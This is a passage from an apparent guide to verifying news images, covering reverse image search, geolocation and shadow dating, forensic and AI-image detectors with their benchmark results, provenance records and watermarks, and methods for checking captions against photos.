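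Embeddings more often go wrong by matching images that look alike but show different things. Two photos of brown water pouring through broken concrete may score as highly similar even if they show different dams a decade apart. Before calling two pictures the same, a fact-checker should compare details that would not recur, such as the shape of a cloud, the position of each bystander or the line of a crack.

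### When the search finds nothing

A search without matches doesn't show that an image is fake. Jhaveri (2026) points out in *The Indicator Guide to building your own reverse image search engine* that public engines cover only openly indexed websites, so a photo in a closed chat group or a private archive won't appear. For some investigations, Jhaveri suggests collecting images from such places and searching them on one's own computer. Engines also hold back some results. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, found in 2025 that Google Lens often limited results for pictures of people. Google's AI Mode answered more readily but mistook one well-known television anchor for another.

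A single reverse image search often fails, even for images with known earlier copies online. When Tonglet, Moens and Gurevych ran such images through Google's reverse search, it returned a usable page with a matching picture for 66.2% of them. A person with several engines and access to social media would do better.

Suppose a fact-checker receives 100 suspicious images, of which 60 are recycled photos, 30 are genuine new photos and 10 are AI-generated. If one search finds earlier copies of 66% of the recycled photos and no other matches, about 60 images remain unmatched: 20 recycled, 30 new and 10 generated. A third of the unmatched images are still old photos. The search also can't separate new photos from generated images, because neither has an earlier copy, so new photos still outnumber generated ones three to one.

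### Working out the place and date

Without an earlier copy of an image, a fact-checker has to rely on details in the scene. Geolocation usually starts with the country and narrows to the exact spot. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Use GeoGuessr Champion to Test Geolocation Accuracy in VLMs* describes how Radu Casapu, a world champion at guessing the location of street-level images, located a rural road. A white house with a red hipped roof suggested Spain or Portugal, and trees that resembled eucalyptus pointed to northern Portugal or Galicia. The signposts were wide and flat, which is common in Spain but not in Portugal, so he correctly chose Galicia.

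That reasoning narrows the location to a region. To confirm the exact spot, an investigator compares the photo with satellite and street-level imagery, looking for several fixed features in the same arrangement. A ridge line behind a church tower is more convincing than either alone, because many towns have a similar tower. Some photos, such as those taken inside a cargo hold, offer almost nothing to compare. Tonglet, Moens and Gurevych describe one of people crowded into an aircraft. It supposedly showed an Indian plane leaving Kabul in 2021, but it actually showed a US plane in the Philippines in 2013.

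Dating an image is mostly a matter of ruling out times when it could not have been taken. A finished building sets the earliest possible date, and an open shop that later closed sets the latest. Election posters, scaffolding and a known flood can narrow the range further. Historical weather records can rule out a day, for example if the street in the photo is dry but a nearby station recorded hours of rain. Matching weather rarely confirms a day, because many other days had similar weather.

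Shadows allow a more exact test once the place is known. On level ground, the ratio of an upright post's shadow to its height is 1/tan(*e*), where *e* is the sun's elevation above the horizon. Outside the tropics, the sun's highest elevation on a given day is 90° minus the difference between the latitude and the sun's *declination*, its angle north or south of the equator. London's latitude is about 51.5° north and the declination around 20 December is about −23.4°, so the sun gets no higher than about 15° and a post's shadow is at least 3.7 times its height. If a photo of a supposed Christmas protest in London shows shadows shorter than the people, it must be from another season. Perspective can distort the ratio, but seldom by that much. Shadows can't identify the year, because the sun follows almost the same path every year. Most paths also occur on two dates within a year, so shadows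 alone often can't settle the date either.

When the visible details aren't enough to establish an image's time, place and event, the photographer may be able to confirm them. A fact-checker can ask for the original file, the frames taken just before and after it, and an account of what was happening outside the picture. Someone who only copied the image will usually struggle to produce the other frames. Photographers in a war or under a repressive government may be at risk if a fact-check names them, so fact-checkers sometimes have to withhold their names.

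### Automating the trace

Much of the earlier research software scored how likely a post was to mislead. Tonglet, Moens and Gurevych instead set the task of stating where the image came from. Their dataset, 5Pils, contains 1,676 images from fact-checks published between 2019 and 2023, with answers to the five questions. GPT-4 extracted the answers from the articles, and three students checked a sample of 50. By majority vote, they judged 94% to 100% of the answers correct, depending on the question. To keep the test realistic, the researchers barred software from using pages published after the fact-check or articles by other fact-checkers, although their filter missed one such article.

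The paper's own system ran a Google reverse search, kept the three pages whose text best fitted the image, and passed these to a language model along with the picture. The best exact-date score was 7.6%, or 19.8% when an answer only needed the right year. Other scores gave credit for near misses. One gave 1/(1 + *d*) to an answer wrong by *d* years, and the best average was 0.394. The paper treats this as an error of about a year and a half, which would be true if every answer missed by the same amount. The true average error was probably larger, because the formula hardly distinguishes a miss of 20 years from one of 30.

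In a review of GPT-4's answers on 100 images, about 32% were fully or partly correct, and another 20% correctly identified the evidence as insufficient. The model gave a wrong answer based on an irrelevant page in 18% of cases, but misread the picture in only 4%. OpenAI's content filter blocked 14%, mostly because the images showed violence, which fact-checkers often see.

*COVE* (Tonglet, Thiem and Gurevych, 2025) extended the task from tracing the image to judging the caption. It first gathers three kinds of evidence: captions from web pages with a closely matching image, Wikipedia entries for people and places that seem to be in the picture, and machine-written descriptions of the scene. The language model Llama 3 uses this evidence to answer seven questions about the image, including its date, place and event. If the date or place is missing, COVE searches Wikipedia for facts that might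 supply it. Finally, a model compares the caption with the answers. COVE skips this comparison and accepts the caption if it is identical to one already published with the same image.

The researchers tested COVE on two benchmarks. NewsCLIPpings consists of news photos, half of them paired with captions from other photos. 5Pils-OOC, which is closer to real fact-checking, has 624 images from 5Pils, each with the false caption from its fact-check and an accurate one that GPT-4 wrote.

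| System | Accuracy on NewsCLIPpings | Accuracy on 5Pils-OOC | False captions caught on 5Pils-OOC | Accurate captions passed on 5Pils-OOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AITR, an earlier checker | 93.5% | 52.6% | 23.9% | 81.4% |
| COVE with Llama 3 | 86.7% | 58.2% | 83.3% | 33.0% |
| COVE with Llama 3, given the true context | 95.1% | 95.9% | 92.1% | 99.7% |

COVE's 58.2% on real cases is a poor result, since guessing would get 50% on either benchmark, and COVE reached that score while rejecting two-thirds of the accurate captions. In the bottom row, the same language model was given the true date, place and event, and it judged nearly all the captions correctly. Some of that success was to be expected, because GPT-4 wrote the accurate captions from the same facts, but the false captions came from real posts and the model still caught 92% of them. The hard part was tracing the image. In a sample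 of errors on 5Pils-OOC, 57% came from wrong context and 37% from missing context, while faulty reasoning by Llama 3 accounted for about 1%. A third of the errors began with CLIP matching a picture to the wrong Wikipedia entry, especially for scenes in Africa and South Asia. Part of the difficulty on this benchmark was artificial, because the researchers gave COVE only the titles of web pages and withheld their publication dates.

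Recovered context may be more useful to people than an automatic verdict. Six students, in two groups of three, judged 90 new captions for 30 images, and each group's answer was decided by majority vote. One group's accuracy rose from 34% to 86% after its members read COVE's account of each image. The other group's accuracy rose from 39% to 60% after its members read explanations by SNIFFER, an earlier system. Because 68 of the 90 captions were false, rejecting every caption would have scored 76%, which only the COVE group beat. The study was small and used only images for which the systems had already caught one false caption.

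A newer system, *NewsRECON* (Tonglet, Gurevych and colleagues, 2026), is designed for images that have no earlier copy to find. The researchers collected 88,859 news articles, mainly from *The New York Times*, and trained software to find those about the event or place in a photo. For the main test, they used photos from the same newspaper but removed the articles in which those photos had appeared. With the top three articles as evidence, the small model Qwen2.5-VL-7B named the exact place for 35.5% of photos, up from 32.5% without them, and the exact date for 4.8%, up from 3.2%. The researchers report that the method also helped on 5Pils-OOC images without reverse-search results. An article about the same kind of event is weaker evidence than a copy of the photo, because similar events can happen in the same place more than once, but it gives a fact-checker a place and a week to check.

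### Testing AI models on unpublished photos

VLMs have improved much faster at geolocation than these scores suggest. In June 2025 the investigative group Bellingcat tested 20 models and Google Lens on 25 of its staff's travel photos. A few ChatGPT models, led by OpenAI's o4-mini-high, narrowly beat Lens, and the other models did worse, according to The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025). Bellingcat repeated the test that August with newer models, leaving out five photos it had since published, as GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reports. Google's AI Mode came first this time, and the new GPT-5 did worse than o4-mini-high. Only AI Mode recognised a beach at Noordwijk in the Netherlands, where a Ferris wheel stood behind the dunes. Many older models had chosen Scheveningen, a Dutch resort with a Ferris wheel on its pier, and two versions of GPT-5 chose France.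 With only 20 photos, a few lucky guesses could change the ranking.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* reported that the company's models were approaching superhuman skill at locating outdoor photos. On 6,000 Flickr images, without search tools, Claude Mythos Preview had a median error of 37 km and located 23.7% of them to within 1 km. In an earlier study, the best human players of the location-guessing game GeoGuessr had a median error of 151 km, but they saw different images and could move around the scene.

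Bellingcat then ran a harder test with 52 unpublished photos. In *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, Postma and Ramalho (2026) asked each model for a single set of coordinates per photo. Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. The top models placed more than half of the photos within 25 km of the true location, and several models placed at least 10 within 1 km, but no model came close to finding the exact spot every time. These results broadly match Anthropic's. Postma and Ramalho also added a score that rewards each tenfold reduction in error equally, because GeoGuessr's scoring gives nearly the same score to a miss of 500 metres and one of 5 km.

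A location estimate that is off by 25 km can still show that a shipwreck photo from Libya wasn't taken in Greece, but it may not be precise enough to tell apart two dams on the same river. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos* reports that errors compound when chatbots reason about photos, so a wrong place can also lead to a wrong date. *From Pixels to Places* (2025) tested ten models and found that they were better at locating photos from North America and Western Europe than from regions with less data, and better with city streets and landmarks than with other scenes.

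Bellingcat chose unpublished photos so that no model could look up the answer, so its tests measure how well a model interprets a scene. They don't show which tool is best at finding the old copy of a recycled photo. For the Ethiopian photo, even perfect coordinates would not have shown whether the soldiers were there in 2019 or during the war.

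## Testing whether the image was altered or generated

If a search for earlier copies finds nothing, or finds two versions of a picture that differ, the next step is to examine the file itself. Forensic tools rely on compression traces, sensor noise, lighting and geometry, and the statistical traces that image generators leave.

JPEG, the most common photo format, divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rounds off fine detail within each block, which leaves a faint grid. If someone pastes in a figure from another JPEG, the figure's old grid will usually be out of line with the new one. Only one of the 64 possible offsets aligns the two grids, so a randomly placed figure has a 1 in 64 chance of lining up. The figure may also have been compressed more heavily than its surroundings.

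Cameras also leave patterns in their images. Each point on a sensor responds slightly differently to the same light, and most sensors record one colour per pixel, so the camera estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels. Software can remove most of the visible scene and compare the remaining noise across the image. A face pasted in from another camera's photo may have noise that doesn't match the body below it. But this noise is weak, and a platform that shrinks and recompresses uploads can erase it.

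Lighting and perspective can be checked with a ruler. If the sun is the only light source, lines drawn from points on the shadows through the points that cast them should meet at one spot or run parallel. The parallel edges of a long wall should share a vanishing point. These relationships survive compression, but the test needs sharp shadows or straight edges, and general impressions of the light are less reliable. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, asked 192 people to judge images and give reasons. When the images were scans or photos of prints and screens, the share of reasons that cited light and shadow, reflections or overall hue rose from 24% to 42%. Those reasons were less useful for such images because scanning and re-photographing change the colours of both real and generated pictures.

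Many generators build a picture by enlarging a smaller internal version, which can leave regular patterns too faint to see. These patterns appear as peaks when software separates coarse detail from fine detail. Real photos also tend to contain more detail at intermediate scales than generated images do, according to research cited in *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues, 2024).

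### How TruFor locates an edit

*TruFor* (Guillaro, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2022) presents software that combines several of these traces to mark the edited parts of a photo in four steps.

First, a neural network extracts a fingerprint, which is a map of the image with most of the scene removed and the processing traces emphasised. The researchers trained it on 24,757 unaltered photos from 1,475 camera models. They cut the photos into small patches and edited them using 512 possible combinations of resizing, compression and brightness changes. The network learned to produce matching fingerprints only for patches with the same camera model, position in the frame and editing history. This stage of training used no forgeries, so the network doesn't depend on recognising a particular editing tool. A pasted object stands out in the fingerprint because it breaks the pattern around it.

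Second, TruFor uses the fingerprint and the colour image to give each pixel an anomaly value between 0 and 1. Some genuine areas also get high values because their statistics are unusual.

The third step estimates how reliable each anomaly value is. Let *g* be 1 for an edited pixel and 0 for a genuine one, and let *a* be its anomaly value. In training, the target for the confidence value is *t* = (1 − *g*)(1 − *a*) + *ga*. A genuine pixel with an anomaly value of 0.9 has a target of 0.1, so the network learns to assign low confidence to similar areas.

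Finally, TruFor reduces both maps to eight numbers and computes one score for the whole image, using the confidence values as weights. Suppose four regions have anomaly values of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, with confidence of 0.9 in the first three and 0.1 in the last. The plain average is 0.30, but the weighted average is 0.36/2.8, or about 0.13, because the last region's low confidence reduces its effect on the score.

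The weighting greatly reduces false alarms. On a test set made from web photos, a simpler version that used only the highest anomaly value was right 50.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. The full system was right 90.5% of the time, but this fell to 67.5% after the researchers resized and recompressed the images. Processing by social media platforms caused similar losses. On one set of forgeries, TruFor's F1 score for finding the edited pixels was 0.93 on the original files, 0.69 after Facebook processed them and 0.47 after WhatsApp did.

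TruFor can't detect images that are entirely AI-generated. Newer AI editors that follow typed instructions cause a related problem because they often redraw the whole picture to make a small change (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues, 2026, *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations*). This leaves no boundary between old and new pixels for software to find.

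### How B-Free detects generated images

Detectors of AI-generated images learn from large sets of real and generated examples, and they can easily learn a difference that has nothing to do with whether an image was generated. If the real examples are JPEGs and the generated ones are not, a detector can score well just by recognising JPEG compression. Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues designed a detector called B-Free to avoid such shortcuts.

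They used the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1 to redraw 51,517 real photos, keeping the content of each the same. A photo of a dog on a sofa, for example, would be paired with a generated image of the same dog on the same sofa, so the main difference for a model to learn was the traces left by the generator. They also made versions in which the generator replaced an object, and versions with the original background restored, making six generated images per photo. They used these images and the real photos to train DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model.

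B-Free scores crops of 504 by 504 pixels from a new image and averages the scores. It doesn't shrink the image first, because shrinking can remove the traces it needs.

The choice of training images made a large difference. When the researchers trained the same model on fakes generated from text descriptions of the photos, its *balanced accuracy* was 61.9%, compared with 96.4% for the full B-Free method. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of real images passed, so guessing gets 50%. On 1,400 copies of images that had gone viral, B-Free was still about 92% accurate many days after the first post, while most rivals had fallen below 70% after one day. The researchers warn that B-Free will very likely fail on future generators that work in a completely different way.

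Their comparison also shows why *AUC*, the score many papers report, can mislead. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real image. The version trained on text descriptions had an AUC of 93.5%, so it usually ranked fakes above real photos. But its balanced accuracy was poor because the standard cut-off of 0.5 was wrong for its scores. A fact-checker with a single image has no other images to rank it against and seldom knows the right cut-off.

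### How accuracy changes outside the laboratory

For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 1,975 images with realistic faces that people had flagged as possible fakes in 2024. Three open-source detectors had AUCs of 94% to 99% on their original test sets but only 52% to 56% on these images. The best commercial detector was 82% accurate. It caught 71% of the fakes, and 99% of the images it labelled fake were fake.

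Newer detectors do very well on clean tests. FOX, built by Giakoumoglou and colleagues, had an average AUC of 97.4% on 14 generators absent from its training. *RED* (2026) reports an average precision of 98.0% across 18 recent generators, including GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana Pro. Both AUC and average precision measure how well a detector ranks fakes above real images. In *RED*, average precision stayed at 96.5% after strong JPEG compression and fell to 92.4% after blurring.

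Detectors may not work well on images from generators they weren't trained on, though. In *SciFigDetect* (2026), a detector trained on scientific figures generated by OpenAI's GPT recognised 87.5% of other GPT figures but only 26.1% of those from Google's Nano Banana. Scientific figures differ from news photos, so the size of the drop may differ too, but many tests show the same weakness.

Adding more generators to the training data can also make a detector worse at recognizing real photos. *SSAFE* (2026) compared detectors trained on different datasets. One trained on 50,000 images covering 35 generation methods caught every GPT-Image-1 picture but recognized only 29.7% of real photos as real. Another trained on 10,000 images covering eight methods caught 94.2% of the GPT-Image-1 pictures and recognized 98.3% of the real photos.

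Li and colleagues tested how well detectors work on images that have been shared online or recaptured. They sent 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images through platforms such as WhatsApp, Facebook and X two to six times. They made another set by scanning or photographing prints and by photographing screens and projections. The table covers four of the 17 detectors they tested and gives the share of generated images each one caught.

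| Detector | Original files | After sharing | After scanning or re-photographing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRCT-ConvB | 93.5% | 92.8% | 64.3% |
| AIDE | 79.0% | 74.7% | 76.0% |
| DIRE | 89.7% | 90.3% | 1.4% |
| SAFE | 98.3% | 0.9% | 2.3% |

SAFE was the best of the four on original files, but it was useless after sharing because it labelled almost everything real, which also raised its accuracy on real images from 88% to 99%. *HEDGE* (2026) found the same pattern when it applied several kinds of damage in a row. Some detectors caught almost no fakes but still labelled more than 90% of real images correctly. A "real" verdict on a blurry, much-forwarded picture may therefore mean only that the traces of fakery are gone.

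Better training can recover some of this loss. *Degradation-Consistent Paired Training* (2026) presents a method that raised average accuracy on damaged images by 9.1 percentage points and lowered it on clean ones by 0.9 points. HEDGE, which combines several detectors, correctly identified 87.8% of fakes and 98.7% of real images in its repeated-damage test. Re-photographed images remain difficult. *SPECTRA-Net* (2026) reports that its detector caught 76.7% of the fakes among Li and colleagues' original images, but 45.4% among the scanned and re-photographed versions.

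People don't reliably recognise generated images either. In the same study by Li and colleagues, participants shown scenes such as wars and disasters recognised 46% of the generated originals and 23% of the shared versions. After seeing a couple of examples, they recognised 59% and 42%. Yet 89% of this group said they tended to call an image AI-generated when they were unsure.

*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant test for fact-checkers. Yu and colleagues used news reports and fact-checks to find 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images, most of which had circulated as evidence for some claim, and added 638 real photos of similar subjects. Earlier collections often took their fakes from accounts that openly post AI pictures.

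| Detector | Fakes caught | Real photos wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy | Average on eight other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-Free | 36.3% | 3.1% | 66.6% | 87% |
| OmniAID | 30.8% | 5.8% | 62.5% | 91% |
| PE-518 | 22.8% | 1.7% | 60.6% | 95% |
| FakeVLM | 66.5% | 49.5% | 58.5% | 72% |

B-Free missed nearly two-thirds of the fakes. PE-518, which had the highest average on the other benchmarks among the ten purely visual detectors, caught fewer than a quarter of these images. General-purpose VLMs did better as a group, partly because they could also use captions, visible watermarks and knowledge of the event. This collection is probably harder than a random sample of generated images, but it is close to what fact-checkers have to judge.

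Small edits were especially hard to detect. Yu and colleagues tested 24 systems on 20 edited images and their originals, and for 17 of these pairs, most systems accepted both versions. In one pair, someone had removed two parked vehicles from a photo of a storefront and submitted the edited photo as proof that a fire hazard was gone. For this pair, no system both accepted the original and flagged the edit.

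In screenshots of posts, the text and buttons around a picture can make a fake harder to detect. When Yu and colleagues cropped them away, visual detectors caught 5 percentage points more fakes on average, and one detector, AIDE, went from 12% to 35%. A screenshot is therefore worth cropping to the picture before testing, and the full version is worth keeping for its caption and any visible watermark.

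Some detectors now explain their verdicts, but the explanation may add no evidence. FOX first decides whether an image is real, then passes that verdict to a separate language model, which describes supporting features. If the verdict is wrong, the model can still write a plausible account of unnatural skin or inconsistent shadows. A fact-checker should look for each feature in the image and ask whether a genuine photo could also have it.

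### Provenance records and watermarks

Software can also record where an image came from when it is created, so nobody has to infer it later. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media organisations, publishes an open standard for these records, which are known to the public as *Content Credentials*. A camera or editing program that supports the standard attaches a list of statements to the file, for example that a certain camera took the photo or that an AI tool changed it. It also computes a cryptographic hash of the image and signs the record with a private key. Anyone can then check that the record came from the holder of that key and that nobody has changed the image or the record since it was signed.

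A valid signature shows who vouches for the file's history, but not that the caption is accurate. A camera will also sign a photo of a staged protest or of a fake image displayed on a screen.

Google DeepMind's *SynthID* is a watermark in an image's pixels. An AI image tool adjusts pixel values in a pattern that people can't see but matching software can detect. The pattern is spread across the picture, so it can survive moderate cropping, resizing and compression.

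| | Content Credentials | SynthID |
|---|---|---|
| What a positive result shows | A particular signer vouches for the file and its recorded history | A participating company's AI tool made or processed the image |
| What it leaves open | Whether the scene was staged and the caption is true | How much the tool changed, and why |
| How the mark gets lost | Screenshots, and uploads or conversions that strip metadata | Heavy editing, severe damage or deliberate removal |
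| What its absence means | Very little, because many cameras and programs add no record | Very little, because many generators don't use SynthID |

A correct watermark result can support a wrong conclusion. For example, on 28 November 2026, US congressman Ro Khanna posted a photo of himself watching a football game on television with his father. According to Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026), OpenAI's verification tool found a SynthID watermark in the photo, which seemed to show that OpenAI's software had created it.

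The next day Khanna explained that he had used AI to blur some family photos for privacy. He posted another version with those photos blocked out, and added that a vent in the room really did look like that, presumably because people had taken it for an AI error. OpenAI's tool found no watermark in this version, and a detector from the company Hive rated it unlikely to contain AI-generated content. Neither result proves that the second picture is an untouched photo, since watermarks can disappear and detectors miss fakes, but Khanna's account fits all the evidence that Lead Stories reports. The watermark in the first version showed that an AI tool had processed the file, but not whether the tool had blurred part of a photo or invented the whole scene.

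Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI generators to mark their output in a machine-readable way. Organisations and professionals who use AI to make a deepfake must disclose that it is AI-made, with a lighter duty for evident satire and art. The timetable adopted in 2024 set both duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving providers of generators already on the market until February 2027 to meet the marking duty.

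The exemptions limit what a fact-checker can infer from a missing label. The marking duty doesn't cover tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially change the input, and the disclosure duty doesn't apply to people acting in a purely personal capacity. A forger can also ignore the law or strip the mark. An unlabelled image may therefore be AI-generated even when the rules are fully in force. It's also possible for a marked image to be largely genuine, as Khanna's photo shows.

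### Weighing a detector score against an original

In October 2026 a TikTok account posted a picture that supposedly showed Donald Trump walking with John F. Kennedy Jr., who died in 1999. Lead Stories' *FAKE Photo Showing Donald Trump Walking With JFK Jr. Is AI-Generated* (2026) reports that Hive's detector put the likelihood of AI-generated content at 99.5% and a second tool, Sightengine, put it at 99%. The fact-checkers also found the original photo, published by *The New York Times* in June 2025, which showed Trump alone.

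A score of 99.5% equals the probability that an image is fake only if the detector is well calibrated for that kind of image. Suppose a fact-checker receives 1,000 images, of which 100 are AI-generated. At its error rates on WildAIGC-Bench, B-Free would flag about 36 of the fakes and 28 of the 900 real photos, so a flag would raise the probability that an image is fake from 10% to 56%. Of the 936 images that it passed, 64 would be fakes, so a pass would lower the probability only to about 7%.

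Hive and Sightengine may have lower error rates, and a score near 100% is usually stronger evidence than a flag alone. Agreement between the two adds some evidence, but less than agreement between independent tests would, because detectors tend to fail on the same images. In WildAIGC-Bench, at least three-quarters of the systems in each of three families missed the same 96 fakes.

The original photo is much stronger evidence. It shows exactly what someone added, and anyone can repeat the comparison without knowing a detector's error rate. The newspaper is very unlikely to have removed a second man from its version, because it published the photo 16 months before the TikTok post and Kennedy had been dead for decades.

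However, an image generated from scratch has no original to compare it with. In that case, a high score is a good reason to investigate further, but further checks are still worthwhile if the score is low.

### Whether detector output helps to judge the claim

In *Fact or Fake?*, Sagar, Bennamoun and colleagues (2026) tested whether a forensic detector improves a checker that judges the image and text together. The checker collected evidence through web searches and image analysis. Two AI models then debated the evidence, and a third gave the verdict. The researchers ran the checker with and without a detector's verdict among the evidence, and also tested five detectors alone.

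The evaluation used MMFakeBench, in which most of the false items involve false text or a mismatch between image and text, and DGM4, which includes more altered faces. The table gives the F1 scores.

| System | MMFakeBench | DGM4 |
|---|---|---|
| Detectors alone | 0.25 to 0.53 | 0.33 to 0.49 |
| Checker with detector output | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Checker without detector output | 0.81 | 0.55 |

The detectors did poorly alone partly because most of the false items in MMFakeBench contained no alteration. The checker also did worse when it received their output. In one DGM4 example, a face had been swapped so smoothly that the detector classified the image as real with high confidence. The checker then stopped examining the image early, found sources that supported the text and accepted the item.

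Image forensics may still be useful for judging claims despite this result. The detectors were weak on both benchmarks, and the newest dated from 2024. Even without them, the checker was right on only 55% of DGM4 items. A more accurate detector might help, especially if the checker gave a "real" verdict little weight. But people can also make the mistake that Sagar and colleagues identify, treating the absence of detectable editing as support for the caption.

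An altered image need not mislead, as Khanna blurred his photo without changing what he used it to show. An authentic image can also accompany a false claim, like the old dam photo, which doesn't show today's collapse. Evidence of alteration matters when it affects what the image is supposed to prove. If a picture is the only evidence that two men met, showing that someone added one of them removes the support for that claim, but showing that an editor only blurred the pictures on the wall behind them leaves open whether they met.

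## Comparing what the caption says with what the image shows

After tracing an image and testing it for alteration, a fact-checker compares it with each statement in the caption. The image may agree with a statement, conflict with it or have no bearing on it. Suppose a caption reads "Thousands marched through Harrow on Friday to demand repairs to the dam", and the photo shows about thirty people with placards about a hospital. The placards conflict with the stated purpose of the march. The photo neither confirms nor rules out that thousands marched, because the rest may be outside the frame. It also doesn't show whether the march took place in Harrow or on Friday.

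A clear conflict between a caption and a picture is strong evidence that they don't belong together. Agreement is much weaker evidence that they do, because many other pictures would fit the caption just as well. Any photo of a broken dam fits the sentence "The dam collapsed today". Much of the software for this step measures how well an image and a text match, so it has the same weakness.

### Scoring an image and a caption by similarity

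CLIP and similar models turn images and texts into embeddings of the same length, so a program can compare a photo directly with a sentence. For an image embedding *a* and a text embedding *b*, each with *n* numbers, the cosine similarity is

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*b*ₙ) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

where |*a*| is the square root of the sum of the squares of *a*'s numbers, and likewise for |*b*|. Dividing by these lengths means that only the direction of each embedding matters.

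Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, few of which mean anything on their own. The invented embeddings below have three each, which stand for floodwater, streets and paperwork.

| Pair | Text embedding | Image embedding | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| False caption "Floodwater fills the streets of Harrow this morning", with an eleven-year-old photo of a flood in another town | (3, 2, 0) | (4, 2, 0) | 16 / (√13 × √20) ≈ 0.99 |
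| Accurate caption "Flood insurance claims rose by a tenth last year", with a stock photo of a form and a calculator | (3, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 4) | 8 / (√13 × 4) ≈ 0.55 |

A checker that flagged everything below 0.7 would pass the false pair and flag the accurate one. Real scores are usually lower and closer together. With CLIP, a well-matched photo and caption often score only about 0.3, so developers have to set the cut-off using labelled examples.

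The ranking in the table follows from CLIP's training on 400 million image-text pairs from the web, which raised the similarity of images and texts that appeared together. Flood photos appear with words about floods, so the model learns that connection well. The year and the town are often invisible in the picture, and replacing "this morning" with "in 2015" may hardly change the text embedding. Anyone who wants to pass off an old photo as new will also choose one that suits the caption.

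Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach (2021) note in *NewsCLIPpings* that honest news captions often mention people and things that the photo doesn't show. For example, a picture editor with a story about insurance has no obvious photo to choose and may use one of a calculator. A low score for how well the caption matches the image may therefore mean only that the subject is hard to photograph.

### How NewsCLIPpings built its false pairs

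Luo and colleagues wanted a benchmark of real photos with the wrong captions, but random swaps were too easy to spot. When they gave CLIP a news caption with its true photo and four random ones, it chose the true photo 97% of the time. So they took real captions from *The Guardian*, the BBC, *USA Today* and *The Washington Post*, and used software to find a plausible wrong photo for each one. They did this in four ways:

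- the photo whose embedding was closest to the caption's
- the photo whose own caption was closest in meaning
- a photo of the same person in a different setting
- a photo of a similar scene from a different event.

One caption described the Fukushima nuclear plant after Japan's earthquake and tsunami. Matching the caption with photos found a photo of a flood in New York, and matching by scene found one of a highway in Chile that an earthquake had wrecked. The original and replacement photos had to be at least 30 days apart. Their captions could not share any names, except in the same-person method.

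The researchers then discarded weak matches until CLIP scored a caption's own photo above the wrong one only half the time. Every caption appears once with its own photo and once with a wrong one, so a model can't succeed by reading the text alone.

These steps made the benchmark hard for the models of 2021. A classifier built on CLIP was 60% accurate on a balanced mix of the four types, compared with 50% for guessing. It correctly identified half of the false pairs and 70% of the true ones. Training on all the available pairs raised its accuracy to 66%.

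People did about as well, averaging 65.6% accuracy when five online workers judged each of 200 pairs without a search engine. They accepted 96.2% of the true pairs but rejected only 35.0% of the false ones. Luo and colleagues conclude that the false pairs often misled the workers. However, the workers were asked "Could this image belong to the given caption?", and the sensible answer for a flood photo with a flood caption is yes, even for someone who has doubts. The result is better evidence that the false pairs were plausible than that the workers believed them. Workers were right 58.9% of the time when they said a search engine would help, and 76.0% of the time otherwise.

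Later systems scored much higher, partly because the similarity between image and caption was enough to classify many pairs. In *Similarity over Factuality*, Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues (2024) trained a small classifier on only the cosine similarity between the image and the caption, and it labelled 80.7% of NewsCLIPpings pairs correctly. Luo and colleagues had balanced the dataset using scores from one small version of CLIP, but the larger version used in 2024 could apparently still tell many of the pairs apart. On VERITE, a set of 1,000 hand-labelled pairs, the same method separated true pairs from out-of-context ones with 70.9% accuracy.

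So similarity is informative, but Papadopoulos and colleagues found that models relying on it did worse when the false caption changed a name, date or place, which are the usual changes when someone reuses an old photo. The same team built AITR, the checker that did very well on NewsCLIPpings but did barely better than guessing on real fact-checked images in the COVE experiments. NewsCLIPpings was still the largest benchmark for out-of-context news in 2025, according to *Multi-MLLM Knowledge Distillation for Out-of-Context News Detection* (2025).

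### Comparing two captions of the same image

If a search has found an earlier copy of the image, software can compare the old caption with the new one instead of having to judge a date or place from the pixels. *COSMOS* (Aneja, Bregler and Nießner, 2021) turned this idea into a rule that an image is out of context if two captions describe the same part of it but mean different things.

Their system first uses an object detector to draw boxes around up to ten objects in the image. A model then scores both captions against each object and keeps the best match for each caption. Finally, the system checks how much the two chosen boxes overlap and how similar the captions are. It measures overlap as the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For example, two boxes of 100 units each that share 80 units cover 120 in total, so their overlap is 0.67. If the overlap is above 0.5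 and the caption similarity is below 0.5, the system labels the image out of context.

The boxes matter because two very different captions can both be true of one photo. "The mayor opens the new fire station" and "Volunteers restored this 1950s engine" have little in common, but one describes a person and the other a vehicle beside her. On 1,700 images with two captions each, half of them out of context, the full system was right 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a model that compared only the texts. Aneja and colleagues trained their model without examples of misuse, using 160,000 news images and teaching it to score each image's own caption above a random one.

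The rule has a gap, because two captions can differ in meaning without contradicting each other. "A firefighter rests after the blaze" and "This father of three has worked since dawn" could both be true of the same man, but the rule would probably flag them. It would probably pass two captions that differ only in the date.

MultiCaption, the dataset that includes the photo of the sinking migrant boat, focuses directly on contradiction between captions. Frade and colleagues count two captions as contradictory if they can't both be true of the same image or video. A vaguer caption doesn't contradict a more specific one. The dataset has 11,088 pairs of captions in 64 languages. In 2,957 of those pairs, the two captions are in different languages, most often Hindi and English.

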